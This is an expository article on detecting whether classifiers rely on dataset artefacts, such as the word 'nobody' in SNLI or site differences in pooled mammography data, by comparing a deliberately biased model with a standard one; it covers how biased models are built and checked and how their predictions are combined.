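# Pairing a deliberately biased model with a standard one to detect reliance on dataset artefacts

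## Dataset artefacts and why one model's accuracy hides them

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as "fracture" or "no fracture". People usually judge it by its accuracy on a held-out test set, a part of the data that they put aside before training. A classifier can reach high accuracy by using the information that a competent person would use, or by using a dataset artefact, which is a feature that predicts the label because of how people collected the data and not because of the task. For example, if all the fractures in a collection of X-rays came from one hospital, the look of that hospital's images would be an artefact.

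Reliance is the degree to which a model's predictions depend on an artefact. One family of methods estimates it with two models. Researchers deliberately build a biased model to predict only or mainly from the artefact. They then examine it alongside the model whose reliance is in question, a standard model trained in the ordinary way on the full input.

### The word "nobody"

The best-known example comes from natural language inference (NLI). The task is to decide whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis (makes it definitely true), contradicts it, or leaves it open (labelled "neutral").

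The Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset, SNLI, holds about 570,000 such pairs. To build it, Samuel Bowman and colleagues showed crowd workers captions of Flickr photographs and had them write three hypotheses for each caption, one per label (*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, 2015). Workers who have to write many false sentences about captions may take shortcuts, such as saying that nobody is doing the thing described or that the person is asleep. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues found such habits behind all three labels and traced some of them to the worked example in the instructions (*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, 2018). The premise in that example was about two dogs running through a field, and the entailed hypothesis was "There are animals outdoors". In the dataset, "animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words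 most strongly associated with entailment.

The extreme case is the word "nobody", which Chen (2024), in *No More Distractions*, found with the contradiction label 99% of the time in the SNLI training data. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) lists 52 occurrences of the word, all in contradictions.

The problem is the mix of examples, and these examples can all be labelled correctly. "Nobody is sleeping" contradicts "A person is sleeping". But "Nobody is on the beach" follows from a premise about an empty beach, and SNLI has almost no pairs like that.

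Collecting more data by the same procedure does not remove the skew, and *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) uses a small model to show why. Suppose a task has two labels, and a word occurs equally often with each in a fair sample. Whoever collects the data throws away a fraction *r* of the examples in which the word has the less expected label, and draws again. For every example kept with the expected label, on average 1 − *r* remain with the other, so the expected label's share among examples containing the word is 1/(2 − *r*). With *r* = 0 the share is one half, with *r* = 0.5 it is two thirds, and as *r* approaches 1, so does the share. The share does not depend on the size of the dataset, so a larger dataset only makes the skew easier to detect.

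Gardner and colleagues define artefacts more broadly than many people would. They hold that no single word in a language-understanding task should carry any information about the label, so every such correlation counts as spurious. This includes "amazing" in film reviews, even though it does tend to mean that the reviewer liked the film. They concede that a system built just to sort reviews should use that word. What counts as an artefact therefore depends partly on the classifier's purpose, which somebody has to decide before measuring anything.

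*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that NLI hypotheses written by language models, like those written by crowd workers, can reveal the label.

### Why the held-out test does not help

Researchers usually create a test set by randomly splitting one collection, so any skew in the collection appears in both the training and test data. Suppose 100 SNLI test hypotheses contain "nobody" and 99 of them are contradictions. A model that ignores the premise and answers "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains "nobody" gets 99 right, while a model that correctly uses both sentences gets all 100. In a test set of nearly ten thousand pairs, that one extra correct answer raises accuracy by only about 0.01 percentage points.

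To detect reliance on an artefact, one has to separate bias-aligned examples, where the artefact points to the right label, from bias-conflicting examples, where it points to a wrong one. A contradiction containing "nobody" is bias-aligned. Ordinary accuracy averages over both groups and mostly reflects the bias-aligned examples, which outnumber bias-conflicting ones when an artefact predicts the label.

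Chen did this sorting word by word for a small language model trained on SNLI, which had an overall accuracy of 89.1%. On examples with "sleeping" in the premise or hypothesis, the model got 98% right where the label was the word's usual one and 85% where it was not. For "friends" the figures were 96% and 71%. But for "cat" they were 95% and 94%, and for "tv" the model made no errors in either group. Both words are heavily skewed in the data, so a skewed word does not guarantee a gap. The "cat" figures also count examples containing "catch". All these numbers come from a short course project that does not give the size of the groups, and the bias-conflicting ones may be tiny, so the results are more useful as an example of the sorting than as a measurement of the model.

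The more thorough remedy is a shifted test set, in which the link between artefact and label is broken or reversed. In one such set for answering questions about images, the most common answer to questions that begin "What sport" is "skiing", whereas in the training data it is "tennis". A model that simply gives the most common training answer does badly on this set. To build a shifted test set, somebody has to know the artefact and then find or make suitable examples, and for many tasks nobody has done so.

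### A mammography score that rose on pooling

The same thing happens in medicine, where the artefact is rarely as easy to spot as a word. Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues (2023), in *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*, trained a network to detect cancer on exams from a US medical centre and a UK database. They evaluated it by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen cancer exam scores higher than a randomly chosen cancer-free one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

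The network scored 0.838 on the US screening exams and 0.892 on the UK exams. It scored 0.945 on the two sets combined, higher than on either alone.

The make-up of the test set explains this. Only 0.9% of the US exams showed cancer, against 31.4% of the UK ones, because the UK collection was deliberately rich in cancers. That difference is an artefact of how people assembled the data and has nothing to do with breast tissue. Most of the cancers therefore came from the UK and most of the cancer-free exams from the US. Based on the published counts, about 77% of the comparisons behind the pooled AUC pair a UK exam with cancer and a US exam without it. A network can rank many of these pairs correctly just by giving every UK exam a somewhat higher score. This doesn't help within a single country, so the separate scores stay lower.

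Tsue and colleagues then compared a bias-aligned subset (UK cancers with US non-cancers) with a bias-conflicting one (US cancers with UK non-cancers). The network's AUC was 0.367 higher on the first. When they retrained it on equal numbers of cancers from each source and equal numbers of non-cancers from each, the gap shrank to 0.092. The scores within each country rose to 0.861 and 0.918, but the pooled score fell to 0.920, so choosing by pooled score would have favoured the network that did worse within each country.

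The size of these effects should be treated with caution, because the US test set had only 102 cancers, which puts the improvement there well within the margin of error, and because a company, Whiterabbit AI, funded the work. The inflation of the pooled score is hard to dispute, since it follows arithmetically once the network scores one country higher.

### Present, usable, used

People tend to run three questions together here. Is the artefact in the data? Could a model use it? Does *this* model use it?

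Counting can show that an artefact is present, for example by tallying the labels that occur with "nobody" or the share of cancers in each country. To find out whether a model could use the artefact, one can build a biased model and measure its accuracy. A classifier that sees only the hypotheses of SNLI labels 67% of them correctly in the experiment by Gururangan and colleagues and 69% in the one by Poliak and colleagues, while always giving the most common label would score 34%. The hypotheses therefore contain a good deal of information about the labels, and a biased model alone is enough to show both that the artefact is present and that a model could use it.

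It has not answered the third, as the mammography study shows. Many mammograms carry view markers, small annotations in the margin that record which breast the image shows and from which angle. Tsue and colleagues trained a network on images of the markers alone, and it still reached an AUC of 0.691 on the US exams (and 0.542 on the UK ones), so the markers were usable. Yet the cancer network described above did not use them, because the team had erased everything outside the breast before training it.

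Finding traces of the artefact inside the model is also not enough to show that its predictions depend on it. A simple classifier could tell from the cancer network's internal features which country an exam came from, with an AUC of 0.872, but this does not measure how much the cancer score depended on that information. The experiments in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* show that, for sensitive attributes such as age, how strongly a clinical model encodes the attribute is a poor guide to how much its predictions depend on it.

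One can sometimes test reliance directly, without a second model. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) put the word "nobody" in front of SNLI hypotheses that the premise entailed, and one of their models labelled 99.43% of them as contradictions. "Nobody" is a negation, so a few of those changes may be fair readings of a garbled sentence, but a rate that close to 100% looks much more like a response to the word alone. Gardner and colleagues gave a different SNLI model single-word inputs and compared 50 words skewed towards a label with 50 that were not. The skewed words raised the probability of their label by 8 to 15 percentage points on average. They warn that one-word inputs are very unnatural, and that the model may treat the same words differently in a real sentence.

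Both tests work because one can type a word into a text. There is no comparable way to insert "comes from the British database" into a mammogram, or a faint overall style into an essay. In such cases, the biased model supplies the prediction that the artefact alone would give for each example, and one can compare the standard model's behaviour with it. How well this works depends a lot on how good the biased model is.

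### Bias in the other sense

The word "bias" is confusing in this literature because it has three meanings. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that several works call the artefacts themselves "dataset biases", while in most public discussion a biased system is one that treats some group of people unfairly. International standards define bias very broadly, as any systematic difference in treatment. By that definition, *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024) notes, a classifier needs bias to work, since its job is to tell cases apart.

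Here a biased model is one that predicts from an artefact, whether or not it treats anyone unfairly. A model that relies on the word "nobody" is biased in this sense but harms no group. A model can also be unfair without relying on an artefact, for instance because it was trained on too few examples from one group to perform well on them.

Dependence on a predictive feature is also unfair when the feature is membership of a group, or a stand-in for it, and the resulting errors fall on that group's members. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) discusses the example of toxicity detection. Minority groups are frequent targets of online abuse, so mentions of them correlate with toxic text even without any accident of data collection. However, a filter that uses the correlation will also flag harmless posts that mention those groups. A paired test can show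 that a model depends on such a feature, but whether the dependence is unfair is a separate judgement about consequences.

### Where the pairs come from

*Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) introduced the form of paired training that a lot of later work builds on. It fits a biased model, trains a second model together with it, and then uses the second model alone. The aim was to produce a model that stays accurate on shifted test sets. Other work from the same year had the same aim, including *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2019), which trains a hypothesis-only classifier alongside the main model. Measuring a model's reliance on artefacts was at most a by-product of this work.

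Pairing a biased model with a standard one to detect reliance on artefacts has never had a literature of its own. Even the pattern in SNLI hypotheses has several names, and *HypoNLI* (2020) lists "annotation artifacts", "statistical irregularities" and "partial-input heuristics" before choosing a fourth. In medical imaging, *SHORTKIT-ML*'s survey of earlier work describes shortcut detection as having developed in several largely parallel traditions. As a result, the useful numbers are often in papers about something else. For example, Mathew's *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) aims to reduce reliance on artefacts, but it also reports how often a standard model and a hypothesis-only model give the same label.

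There are four ways to compare the biased model with the standard one. The first is to combine the predictions of the two trained models and see what the biased model contributes. They can be combined, for instance, as a product of experts, which multiplies their class probabilities and rescales them to sum to one. The second is to train another model with the biased model's predictions added to its own, then use it alone. The difference between this ensemble-trained model and the standard one suggests how much the standard one relied on the artefact. The third is to count the examples where the two models agree and those where both are wrong. The share of identical predictions is their bias agreement. The fourth is to compare their attribution maps, which score each part of an input by how much it contributed to a prediction, to see whether both models use the same words or the same part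 of an image.

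## How the biased model is built and checked

An ideal biased model would predict from the artefact alone. If it misses the artefact, comparing it with the standard model cannot reveal reliance on that artefact. If it has also learned part of the real task, the two models will agree on many examples because both can do the task, and the standard model will seem to rely on the artefact more than it does. Most of the work on building these models dates from 2018 to 2023. Researchers wanted to train better classifiers, so they usually judged a biased model by how much it helped a second model, and only sometimes by how far it relied on the artefact alone.

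### Withholding part of the input

One way to build a biased model is to remove part of the input that the task requires. The hypothesis-only models described earlier work this way, as do question-only models, which answer questions about images without the images. In fact verification, where the task is to decide whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or does neither, a claim-only model works without the evidence.

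Training the biased model on only one part of the input assumes that this part carries no legitimate information about the label, which is only roughly true. A hypothesis such as "A triangle has three sides" follows from any premise, so a model can label it correctly without the premise. The problem is greater with claims, because a language model may be able to label a claim as false using facts learned in training, and its claim-only accuracy would then partly reflect that knowledge. This method also misses any artefact that involves both parts of the input, such as the number of words that the premise and hypothesis share.

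Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, point out that a partial-input model is likely to fit the examples it trained on, so almost all of them would seem solvable from the artefact alone. They wanted to sort the training examples by how well the hypothesis predicts the label, so they averaged the model's probability for the correct label over all its passes through the data. To measure reliance on artefacts, it is simpler to use the biased model only on examples it did not train on.

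### Hand-chosen features and recorded attributes

If researchers already know the artefact, they can give the biased model only features that measure it. Clark and colleagues did this for MNLI, a successor to SNLI that covers more genres of text. Their features included whether every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, what share of its words do, and whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Ensemble Methods for Model Robustness Improvement of Text Classifiers*, added the presence of a negation word. A simple statistical model, often logistic regression, predicts label probabilities from such features. It does not receive the sentences themselves, so it cannot learn to compare their meanings.

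This model covers only the artefacts that somebody has listed. Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) note in *Learning from others' mistakes* that finding artefacts is slow and costly, and it may require private details of how the annotators worked. A listed feature can also be real evidence. "A dog is running" shares all its words with "A dog is running in a field" and follows from it, so a good model should give some weight to shared words.

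For medical images, the suspected artefact is often an attribute in the records, such as the patient's sex, the scanner or the hospital. The biased model can then be a lookup table. For the mammography data described earlier, it would score each exam by the cancer rate of its country. Such a table ranks every UK cancer above every US exam without cancer, which is enough for a pooled AUC of at least 0.77 without using any images.

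If the test images have no record of the attribute, one can train a network to predict it from the image, but the network's mistakes then add error to the measurement. Even a perfect record doesn't show whether the attribute is an artefact. Sex, for example, affects the risk of many diseases, so a model that predicts disease from sex alone may be right for sound medical reasons.

### Small models and small training sets

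When researchers don't know what the artefact is, they assume that artefacts are usually easier to learn than the task, and that a limited model will therefore learn the artefact and little else.

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, tested this with an artificial artefact, a digit added to the hypothesis in 30% of the MNLI training examples. The digit stood for the correct label in most of these examples and for a wrong one in the rest. They then trained BERT-base, a 2018 language model with 110 million parameters, and tracked its accuracy on two test sets, one with correct digits and one with wrong digits. Early in training, it labelled all examples in the first set correctly and almost none in the second.

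Utama and colleagues found that stopping the training at that point gives a biased model with low confidence. Most of its predictions had a probability of about 0.4, hardly more than the one third expected from guessing among three labels. They got a confident model by training a fresh copy of BERT for three passes over only 2,000 of the 392,000 training examples. They chose these numbers using two rules of thumb, without a shifted test set. The model had to label 60% to 70% of the unseen training examples correctly, and more than 90% of its predictions had to have a probability above 0.9. A model that meets both rules is badly calibrated, which matters when its probabilities are combined with another model's.

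Sanh and colleagues biased their model by limiting its size, and trained it on all the data. The model, TinyBERT, has about 4 million parameters and labelled 67% of the ordinary MNLI test examples correctly, against 84% for BERT-base. They also tested both models on HANS, a shifted test set in which the premise and hypothesis always share most of their words but only half of the hypotheses follow from the premise. TinyBERT was right on 99.80% of the pairs where the hypothesis followed and 0.44% of those where it did not, so it answered "entailment" almost every time. BERT-base scored 98.12% and 26.74%, so it also answered "entailment" for most pairs, but less often than TinyBERT.

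To see what else the small model had learned, Sanh and colleagues took 1,000 training examples on which it was confidently wrong and sorted them by hand. In 43% it had predicted contradiction where the hypothesis contained a negation, and in another 43% it had predicted entailment where the sentences shared at least five words. Both patterns were already known, but the researchers also noticed that the model tended to predict contradiction when it saw words such as "dull" and "boring". A biased model of this kind can therefore help researchers find possible artefacts that nobody has listed, but they still have to read through its errors.

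In *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance*, Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2023) used the same assumption to flag possible artefacts in image data. They argue that a hard problem is unlikely to have a trivial solution, so a very simple network that does nearly as well as a large one has probably found an artefact. They coloured handwritten digits so that each digit could be identified by its colour. A simple classifier scored 97.04% on these images and a large network 99.90%, a gap of less than 3 percentage points. On the uncoloured digits the gap was almost 9 points (90.80% against 99.62%). On photographs from 200 classes, where each class had its own artistic style, the simple classifier scored 70.10% and the large network 88.0%, compared with 8.54% and 41.43% on the plain photographs.

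This signal is hard to use because an auditor usually lacks a version of the dataset without the artefact. Dagaev and colleagues had one for each dataset, so they could see that the gap had shrunk. A simple classifier can also do well just because the task is easy, as with one that gets 90.80% on plain digits.

The simple classifier was meant to be the biased model, but it relied on colour less than the large network did. After training on coloured digits, it recognised 61.73% of the uncoloured ones, while the large network recognised only 38.41%. These figures are averages over ten runs that varied a lot. Low capacity limits what a model can learn, but it does not ensure that the model learns the artefact.

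Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training*, derive the biased model from the main model's shallow representations and train both together, so they don't need a separate small network. This may be convenient for training, but it is awkward for measurement because the biased model depends on the model it is supposed to test.

### A loss that favours easy examples

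Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, kept the full-size network and the full data but changed the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. The usual choice for a classifier is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of *p*, the probability that the model gives to the correct label. It pushes hardest on the examples that the model gets wrong. To train their biased network, Nam and colleagues used the generalized cross-entropy instead:

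GCE = (1 − p^q) / q

Here *q* is a number between 0 and 1 that the researcher chooses. As *q* approaches 0, the formula turns into ordinary cross-entropy. For larger *q*, each example's gradient is its cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q. With *q* = 0.5 this factor is the square root of *p*, so an example whose correct label the network gives a probability of 0.81 keeps 90% of its gradient, while one at 0.04 keeps only 20%. The patterns the network learns easily at the start therefore shape it more and more, and it largely ignores examples that don't fit them.

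A second network trains at the same time on the same data, and a relative-difficulty score decides how much each example counts for it:

W = CE(biased) / (CE(biased) + CE(second))

CE is each network's cross-entropy on the example. Suppose the second network gives the correct label a probability of 0.6. If the biased network gives it 0.95, the score is about 0.09, and the example gets little weight. If the biased network gives it 0.05, the score is about 0.85. Bias-conflicting examples should therefore have high scores, so the score can also identify likely ones when nobody has labelled the artefact.

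The method depends on the artefact being easier to learn than the task, and Nam and colleagues checked what happens when it is not. They first trained a network to recognise digits, with colour as the artefact. On images in which colour and digit were unrelated, it scored 50.34%, while a network trained on such images scored 96.41%. When they swapped the roles, so that the task was to name the colour and the digit was the artefact, the network scored 99.97%, which means it had ignored the artefact. They found the same pattern in photographs, with the object in place of the digit and the type of distortion in place of the colour.

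This is reassuring for anyone who builds a biased model this way, because the artefacts it would miss are ones a standard network also ignored. But colour and digit differ greatly in difficulty, so these experiments provide little evidence about artefacts that are about as hard to learn as the task. A standard model might partly use such an artefact while the biased model partly misses it.

Training the biased network with a special loss, generalized cross-entropy, matters a great deal. When 99% of the training digits had the colour that matched their class, an ordinary network still labelled about 45% of the bias-conflicting digits correctly, while the network trained with the special loss did little better than guessing. The second network scored 74.01% on images with unrelated colours when the biased network used this loss, but 49.90% when the biased network was an ordinary one, about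 the same as with no biased network.

### Training data with the artefact amplified

A model can also be made biased by changing its training data instead of its loss. Reif and Schwartz remove the bias-conflicting examples from a training set and train an ordinary model on the rest. They proposed this as a tougher way to evaluate models, but it also produces a full-size biased model.

They tried three methods of finding the bias-conflicting examples automatically. The first picks examples on which a model has low confidence throughout training. The second does the same with a hypothesis-only model. The third, which had the largest effect, groups examples by a trained model's internal representation of them and picks those whose label is in the minority in their group. For MNLI, they removed 21% of the training set with each method.

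Training on the set amplified by the grouping method made RoBERTa-large, a stronger relative of BERT, rely much more on word overlap. When trained on all of MNLI, the model was right on 56.5% of the HANS pairs where the hypothesis did not follow from the premise. When trained on the amplified set, it was right on 2.9%. Training on a random subset of the same size gave 55.7%, so the drop came from which examples were selected, not from the smaller amount of data.

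Models trained on the amplified sets still scored 88.4% on average on ordinary MNLI data, two points below the 90.4% from the full set. On the bias-conflicting test examples picked out by the grouping method, the model scored 50.5%, well above the one third expected from guessing. It had become very biased about word overlap, but it had also learned much of the task, so its predictions don't reflect the artefact alone.

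Reif and Schwartz trained all their models on thousands of labelled examples, and they note that they did not test models that learn a task from a few examples. People now often use large language models that way, with no training set to shrink or amplify. It is still possible to leave the premise out of a prompt, but a model that has not trained on SNLI may never have learned that "nobody" is associated with contradiction in that dataset, in which case it would represent the artefact poorly.

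### Matching the size to the artefact

Much of this work assumes that a smaller model makes a better biased model. Zhao and colleagues tested this assumption by training biased models of several sizes for each artefact, using examples that carry it. They then trained BERT-base together with each biased model and measured the accuracy of the resulting ensemble-trained model on bias-conflicting examples. Higher accuracy suggests that the biased model captured the artefact better. The table gives the accuracies in per cent, averaged over three runs. FEVER is a fact-verification dataset. The simple classifier is a small neural network for FEVER and logistic regression for MNLI.

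| Biased model | Claim alone predicts the label (FEVER) | Evidence alone predicts the label (FEVER) | All hypothesis words occur in the premise (MNLI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.53 | 88.10 | 28.60 |
| Simple classifier | 87.78 | 94.18 | 38.87 |
| BERT-tiny | 86.89 | 96.03 | 45.27 |
| BERT-mini | 86.81 | 94.97 | 43.03 |
| BERT-small | 87.67 | 94.44 | 40.67 |
| BERT-medium | 87.15 | 94.44 | 36.80 |
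| BERT-base | 89.82 | 93.92 | 37.77 |

The largest biased model did best for patterns in the claim. For word overlap in MNLI, BERT-tiny did best, more than six points ahead of logistic regression, the simplest model. Smaller models were therefore not consistently better in either case, although they tended to be among the BERT models in MNLI.

Some of these differences are unreliable. In the evidence column, the results from BERT-tiny to BERT-base span about two points, and the runs for each size varied by about one point. Training with an evidence-only biased model also raised accuracy on ordinary FEVER data from 86.10% to as much as 93.37%, which is odd because taking a predictive pattern away from a model should not improve it on data where the pattern still works. When Sanh and colleagues trained on FEVER with TinyBERT as the biased model, accuracy on ordinary data fell from 85.61% to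 81.97%. The MNLI column is therefore the safer evidence. Zhao and colleagues also caution that the best biased model for their training method may not be the best for another. That caution applies even more to measurement, since they did not choose the biased model for that purpose.

If the biased model is too large, it can keep the main model from learning the task. Sanh and colleagues trained BERT-base in an ensemble with a biased model of 41.4 million parameters that received the full input. BERT-base then correctly classified 97% of the HANS pairs in which the hypothesis did not follow from the premise, but only 3% of those in which it did, and 28% of ordinary MNLI examples. The biased model had learned so much of the task that BERT-base had little left to learn except to contradict it. A large biased model is less risky when its input is too limited for it to do the task, as with a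 hypothesis-only model.

### Contamination

A biased model is contaminated when it learns the real task as well as the artefact. This can happen to any model that sees the full input, because a few training examples conflict with the artefact and the model can reduce its loss on them by learning something about the task.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing*, measured how much of the intended task the biased networks in Learning from Failure learn. They used coloured digits and photographs of faces, where the task was to judge age and the artefact was gender. In both training sets, 1% of the examples were bias-conflicting. As a reference, they trained biased networks on the recorded colour or gender labels and assumed that these networks followed the artefact perfectly. They then compared accuracy on test data where the artefact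 and the label were unrelated. The networks trained with generalized cross-entropy scored higher than the reference, so they had learned some of the task despite that loss. Averaging the predictions of five such networks did not solve the problem, because their accuracy on this data still rose as training went on.

Removing bias-conflicting examples from the biased network's training data helps the second network. Lee and colleagues removed known shares of these examples, trained the biased network on the remainder with ordinary cross-entropy, and tested the second network on data without the artefact. Removing 80% of the bias-conflicting examples raised the second network's score from 58.48% to 81.58% on the digits and from 62.10% to 79.36% on the faces. When they also removed 80% of the bias-aligned examples, the scores dropped to 63.21% and 69.12%, because the biased network had too little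 data to learn the artefact.

In practice nobody knows which examples to remove, so Lee and colleagues trained five networks for 1,000 steps, out of the 50,000 in a full run, and discarded an example if at least three of them gave the correct label a probability below 0.99. On the digits, where the artefact was artificial, this filter kept 99.96% of the bias-aligned examples and only 1.42% of the bias-conflicting ones. It was less effective on the faces, where it kept 24.37% of the bias-conflicting examples, and least effective on the most realistic artefact, the background in photographs of people's actions, where it kept 51.42%.

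The second network also improved less on the actions (from 70.16% to 73.36%) than on the faces (from 69.24% to 75.08%). These scores are somewhat optimistic because Lee and colleagues report the best test accuracy from each run. Reif and Schwartz's results also suggest that a model can learn a good deal from a small number of bias-conflicting examples. When they put back 20% of the bias-conflicting examples they had removed, the model recovered about half of the accuracy it had lost on such examples.

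### Checks to run first

Before using a biased model for comparison, one should check that it beats chance on ordinary data but not on bias-conflicting data, and that it behaves the same way when retrained from a different random start.

A biased model that beats chance on ordinary data has learned something. For SNLI, its accuracy can be compared with the 67% and 69% reported for hypothesis-only models in 2018, and with the 34% achieved by always giving the most common label. A newer language model may do somewhat better than the 2018 models, but a biased model that scores near 34% is useless.

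The bias-conflicting data help detect contamination, because a model that follows the artefact perfectly should score below chance on them. TinyBERT easily passes this check for word overlap, scoring 0.44% on HANS, where guessing would give 50%. But it scored 46.65% on a "hard" subset of MNLI examples that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong, where guessing would give about 33%. This may be contamination, or word overlap may still help on those examples. Either way, TinyBERT is a good biased model for word overlap but a doubtful one for patterns in the hypothesis.

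The bias-conflicting examples should be identified independently of the biased model, using a recorded attribute, a hand-chosen feature or a separately built test set such as HANS. If they are defined as the examples the model gets wrong, it will score 0% on them whatever it has learned. Where no independent source exists, researchers can plant an artificial artefact, as Utama and colleagues did with digits, but this tests the construction method only on the planted artefact, not on the one they are worried about.

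In the most direct test of stability, Utama and colleagues also trained ten copies of their biased model from different random starts and on different samples of 2,000 examples. Nine performed similarly, labelling 61% to 65% of MNLI correctly, with 72% to 77% on the examples that a simple hypothesis-only model could solve and 48% to 50% on the rest. The tenth never learned anything and stayed at 33%. It would have passed a check on bias-conflicting data alone, so the checks need to be run together.

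Biased models with similar accuracies can still learn different cues. Lee and colleagues found that one of their biased networks focused on the lips in face images and another on the hairstyle. "Gender" comprised several visual cues, and each network had learned some of them. A paired test with only one of these networks could miss reliance on the cues it had not learned, so it is worth repeating the test with several.

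A biased model can also score too well. Phan, in *The Challenge of Debiasing NLI Models*, an unreviewed preprint from 2026, reports 89.40% on SNLI for a hypothesis-only model, almost the same as the 89.69% of the full model. That is about 20 points above the yardstick. The preprint states that the model received only the hypothesis, but its other numbers make this hard to believe. Out of 9,842 examples, the full model got 1,015 wrong and the supposed hypothesis-only model 1,035, where an accuracy of 67% to 69% would mean more than 3,000 errors. The counts for each kind of mistake, such as calling a contradiction neutral, differ by at most 12, and the average losses are 0.2997 and 0.3005. (The 1,035 errors would also give 89.48% and not 89.40%.)

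The most likely explanation is that the biased model did receive the premise, perhaps because both models used the same code to prepare their inputs, though the published figures are not enough to confirm this. Phan used the biased model to train a less biased classifier, found that accuracy fell slightly, and concluded that confidence based on the hypothesis alone mixes artefacts with legitimate signals. If the biased model was in effect a second copy of the standard one, the experiment does not support that conclusion. Pairing the two models to test for artefacts would be just as misleading, because they would probably agree on nearly every example and the standard model would seem to ignore the premise.

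## Combining the predictions of two trained models

Once a biased model has passed these checks, the most direct way to use it is to combine its predictions with the standard model's and see what it adds. This requires no retraining, only the probability that each model gives to each class on labelled examples that neither model has trained on.

### The product of experts

If *p* stands for one model's class probabilities and *b* for the biased model's, Clark and colleagues write their product of experts as

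softmax(log p + log b)

Adding the logarithms multiplies the probabilities, and the softmax function rescales the products to sum to 1. Suppose there are two classes, and the models give the first class probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9. The products are 0.72 for the first class and 0.02 for the second, so the combined probability of the first class is 0.72/0.74, or about 0.97. When both models favour the same class, the combined prediction is more confident than either model's own.

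Bayes' rule shows when this extra confidence is justified. We can split an example *x* into the artefact and the rest of the evidence. Below, *c* is a class, and ∝ means "equal, apart from a factor that is the same for every class".

1. The artefact and the rest together make up the example, so p(c | x) = p(c | artefact, rest).
2. Bayes' rule, applied to the artefact while the rest is held fixed, gives p(c | x) ∝ p(c | rest) × p(artefact | c, rest).
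3. Assume that the artefact and the rest are independent given the label. Then p(artefact | c, rest) = p(artefact | c).
4. A second use of Bayes' rule gives p(artefact | c) = p(c | artefact) × p(artefact) / p(c).
5. The factor p(artefact) is the same for every class, so p(c | x) ∝ p(c | rest) × p(c | artefact) / p(c).

The assumption in step 3 is strong. For the word "nobody", it means that contradictions containing the word are otherwise just like those without it, which is at best roughly true.

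The last line also includes the class prior p(c), the frequency of each class, which the softmax formula lacks. Both models' predictions already reflect the prior, so multiplying them counts it twice unless one divides by it. Clark and colleagues leave it out for reasons specific to their datasets. The classes in MNLI are equally common, their biased models for finding answers in a passage could not easily learn a prior, and in visual question answering they wanted to remove the prior.

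Multiplying the two models' predictions without dividing by the base rate causes large errors when a condition is rare. Suppose 3% of patients have a fracture, and both models predict exactly 3% for a patient because the inputs give no evidence either way. The correct combined prediction is 3%, but the plain product gives about 0.1%.

### A worked example

With two classes, log-odds are easier to work with than probabilities. They are the logarithm of the ratio of one class's probability to the other's. Multiplying the models' probabilities then becomes adding their log-odds, and removing the biased model's contribution becomes subtracting its log-odds. If the classes are equally common, the prior has log-odds of zero and drops out.

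This example uses invented numbers. Two classes are equally common, and every input contains a cue and a real feature. The cue is the artefact and matches the label 90% of the time, while the real feature matches it 80% of the time. The two are independent given the label. The cue therefore adds log-odds of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 in favour of the class it points to, and the real feature adds ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in favour of the class it points to.

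In an example with three standard models, A uses both the cue and the real feature, B uses only the cue, and C uses only the real feature. The biased model also uses only the cue, so its predictions are the same as B's.

When the cue and the feature agree, A's log-odds are 3.58. When they disagree, A's log-odds still favour the cue's class, by 0.81. A therefore gives the same label as B on every example, and both are right 90% of the time, while C is right 80% of the time. If the cue is shuffled so that it points to either class at random, A and B both fall to 50% and C stays at 80%. Comparing labels therefore can't distinguish A from B, even on a shifted test set, although only A has learned anything about the task.

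Subtracting the biased model's log-odds separates A from B. A is left with the 1.39 from the real feature and is right 80% of the time, whether or not the cue is shuffled. B is left with zero on every example, so its predictions are no better than chance.

But the subtraction harms C, which did not rely on the cue. Subtracting 2.20 leaves C with evidence against the class the cue points to, and this outweighs the evidence from the real feature. C then always picks the other class and is right on only 10% of the ordinary examples. Choosing how much to subtract therefore requires knowing how far a model relies on the cue.

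### Fitting a weight

Labelled data can supply that amount. One fits a logistic regression with two inputs, the standard model's log-odds *s* and the biased model's log-odds *b*:

log-odds of the label = v × s + w × b

The regression chooses the weights that make the true labels most probable. The weight *w* is then the amount of the biased model's evidence to add to the standard model's, or subtract from it, for the best predictions.

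On ordinary data, the best prediction gives full weight to both the cue and the real feature. A already does this, so its *w* is 0. C lacks the cue, so its *w* is +1. On shuffled data, the cue is uninformative, so the best prediction uses only the real feature. The cue has to be subtracted from A, so its *w* is −1, while C needs no change, so its *w* is 0.

For B, *s* and *b* are identical, so the regression does not determine how to divide the weight between them. Fixing *v* at 1 solves this, and *w* is then 0 on ordinary data and −1 on shuffled data.

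Labels can also fail to show any reliance on the cue, as with a fourth model, D. It uses the real feature at full strength and the cue at half strength, for log-odds of 1.10. The feature always outweighs the cue, so D gives the same labels as C on every example, and shuffling the cue does not change its accuracy. Its weights of +0.5 and −0.5 show that its confidence still depends on the cue.

| Model | Accuracy, ordinary data | Accuracy, cue shuffled | Accuracy after subtraction (ordinary / shuffled) | Weight *w*, ordinary data | Weight *w*, cue shuffled |
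|---|---|---|---|---|---|
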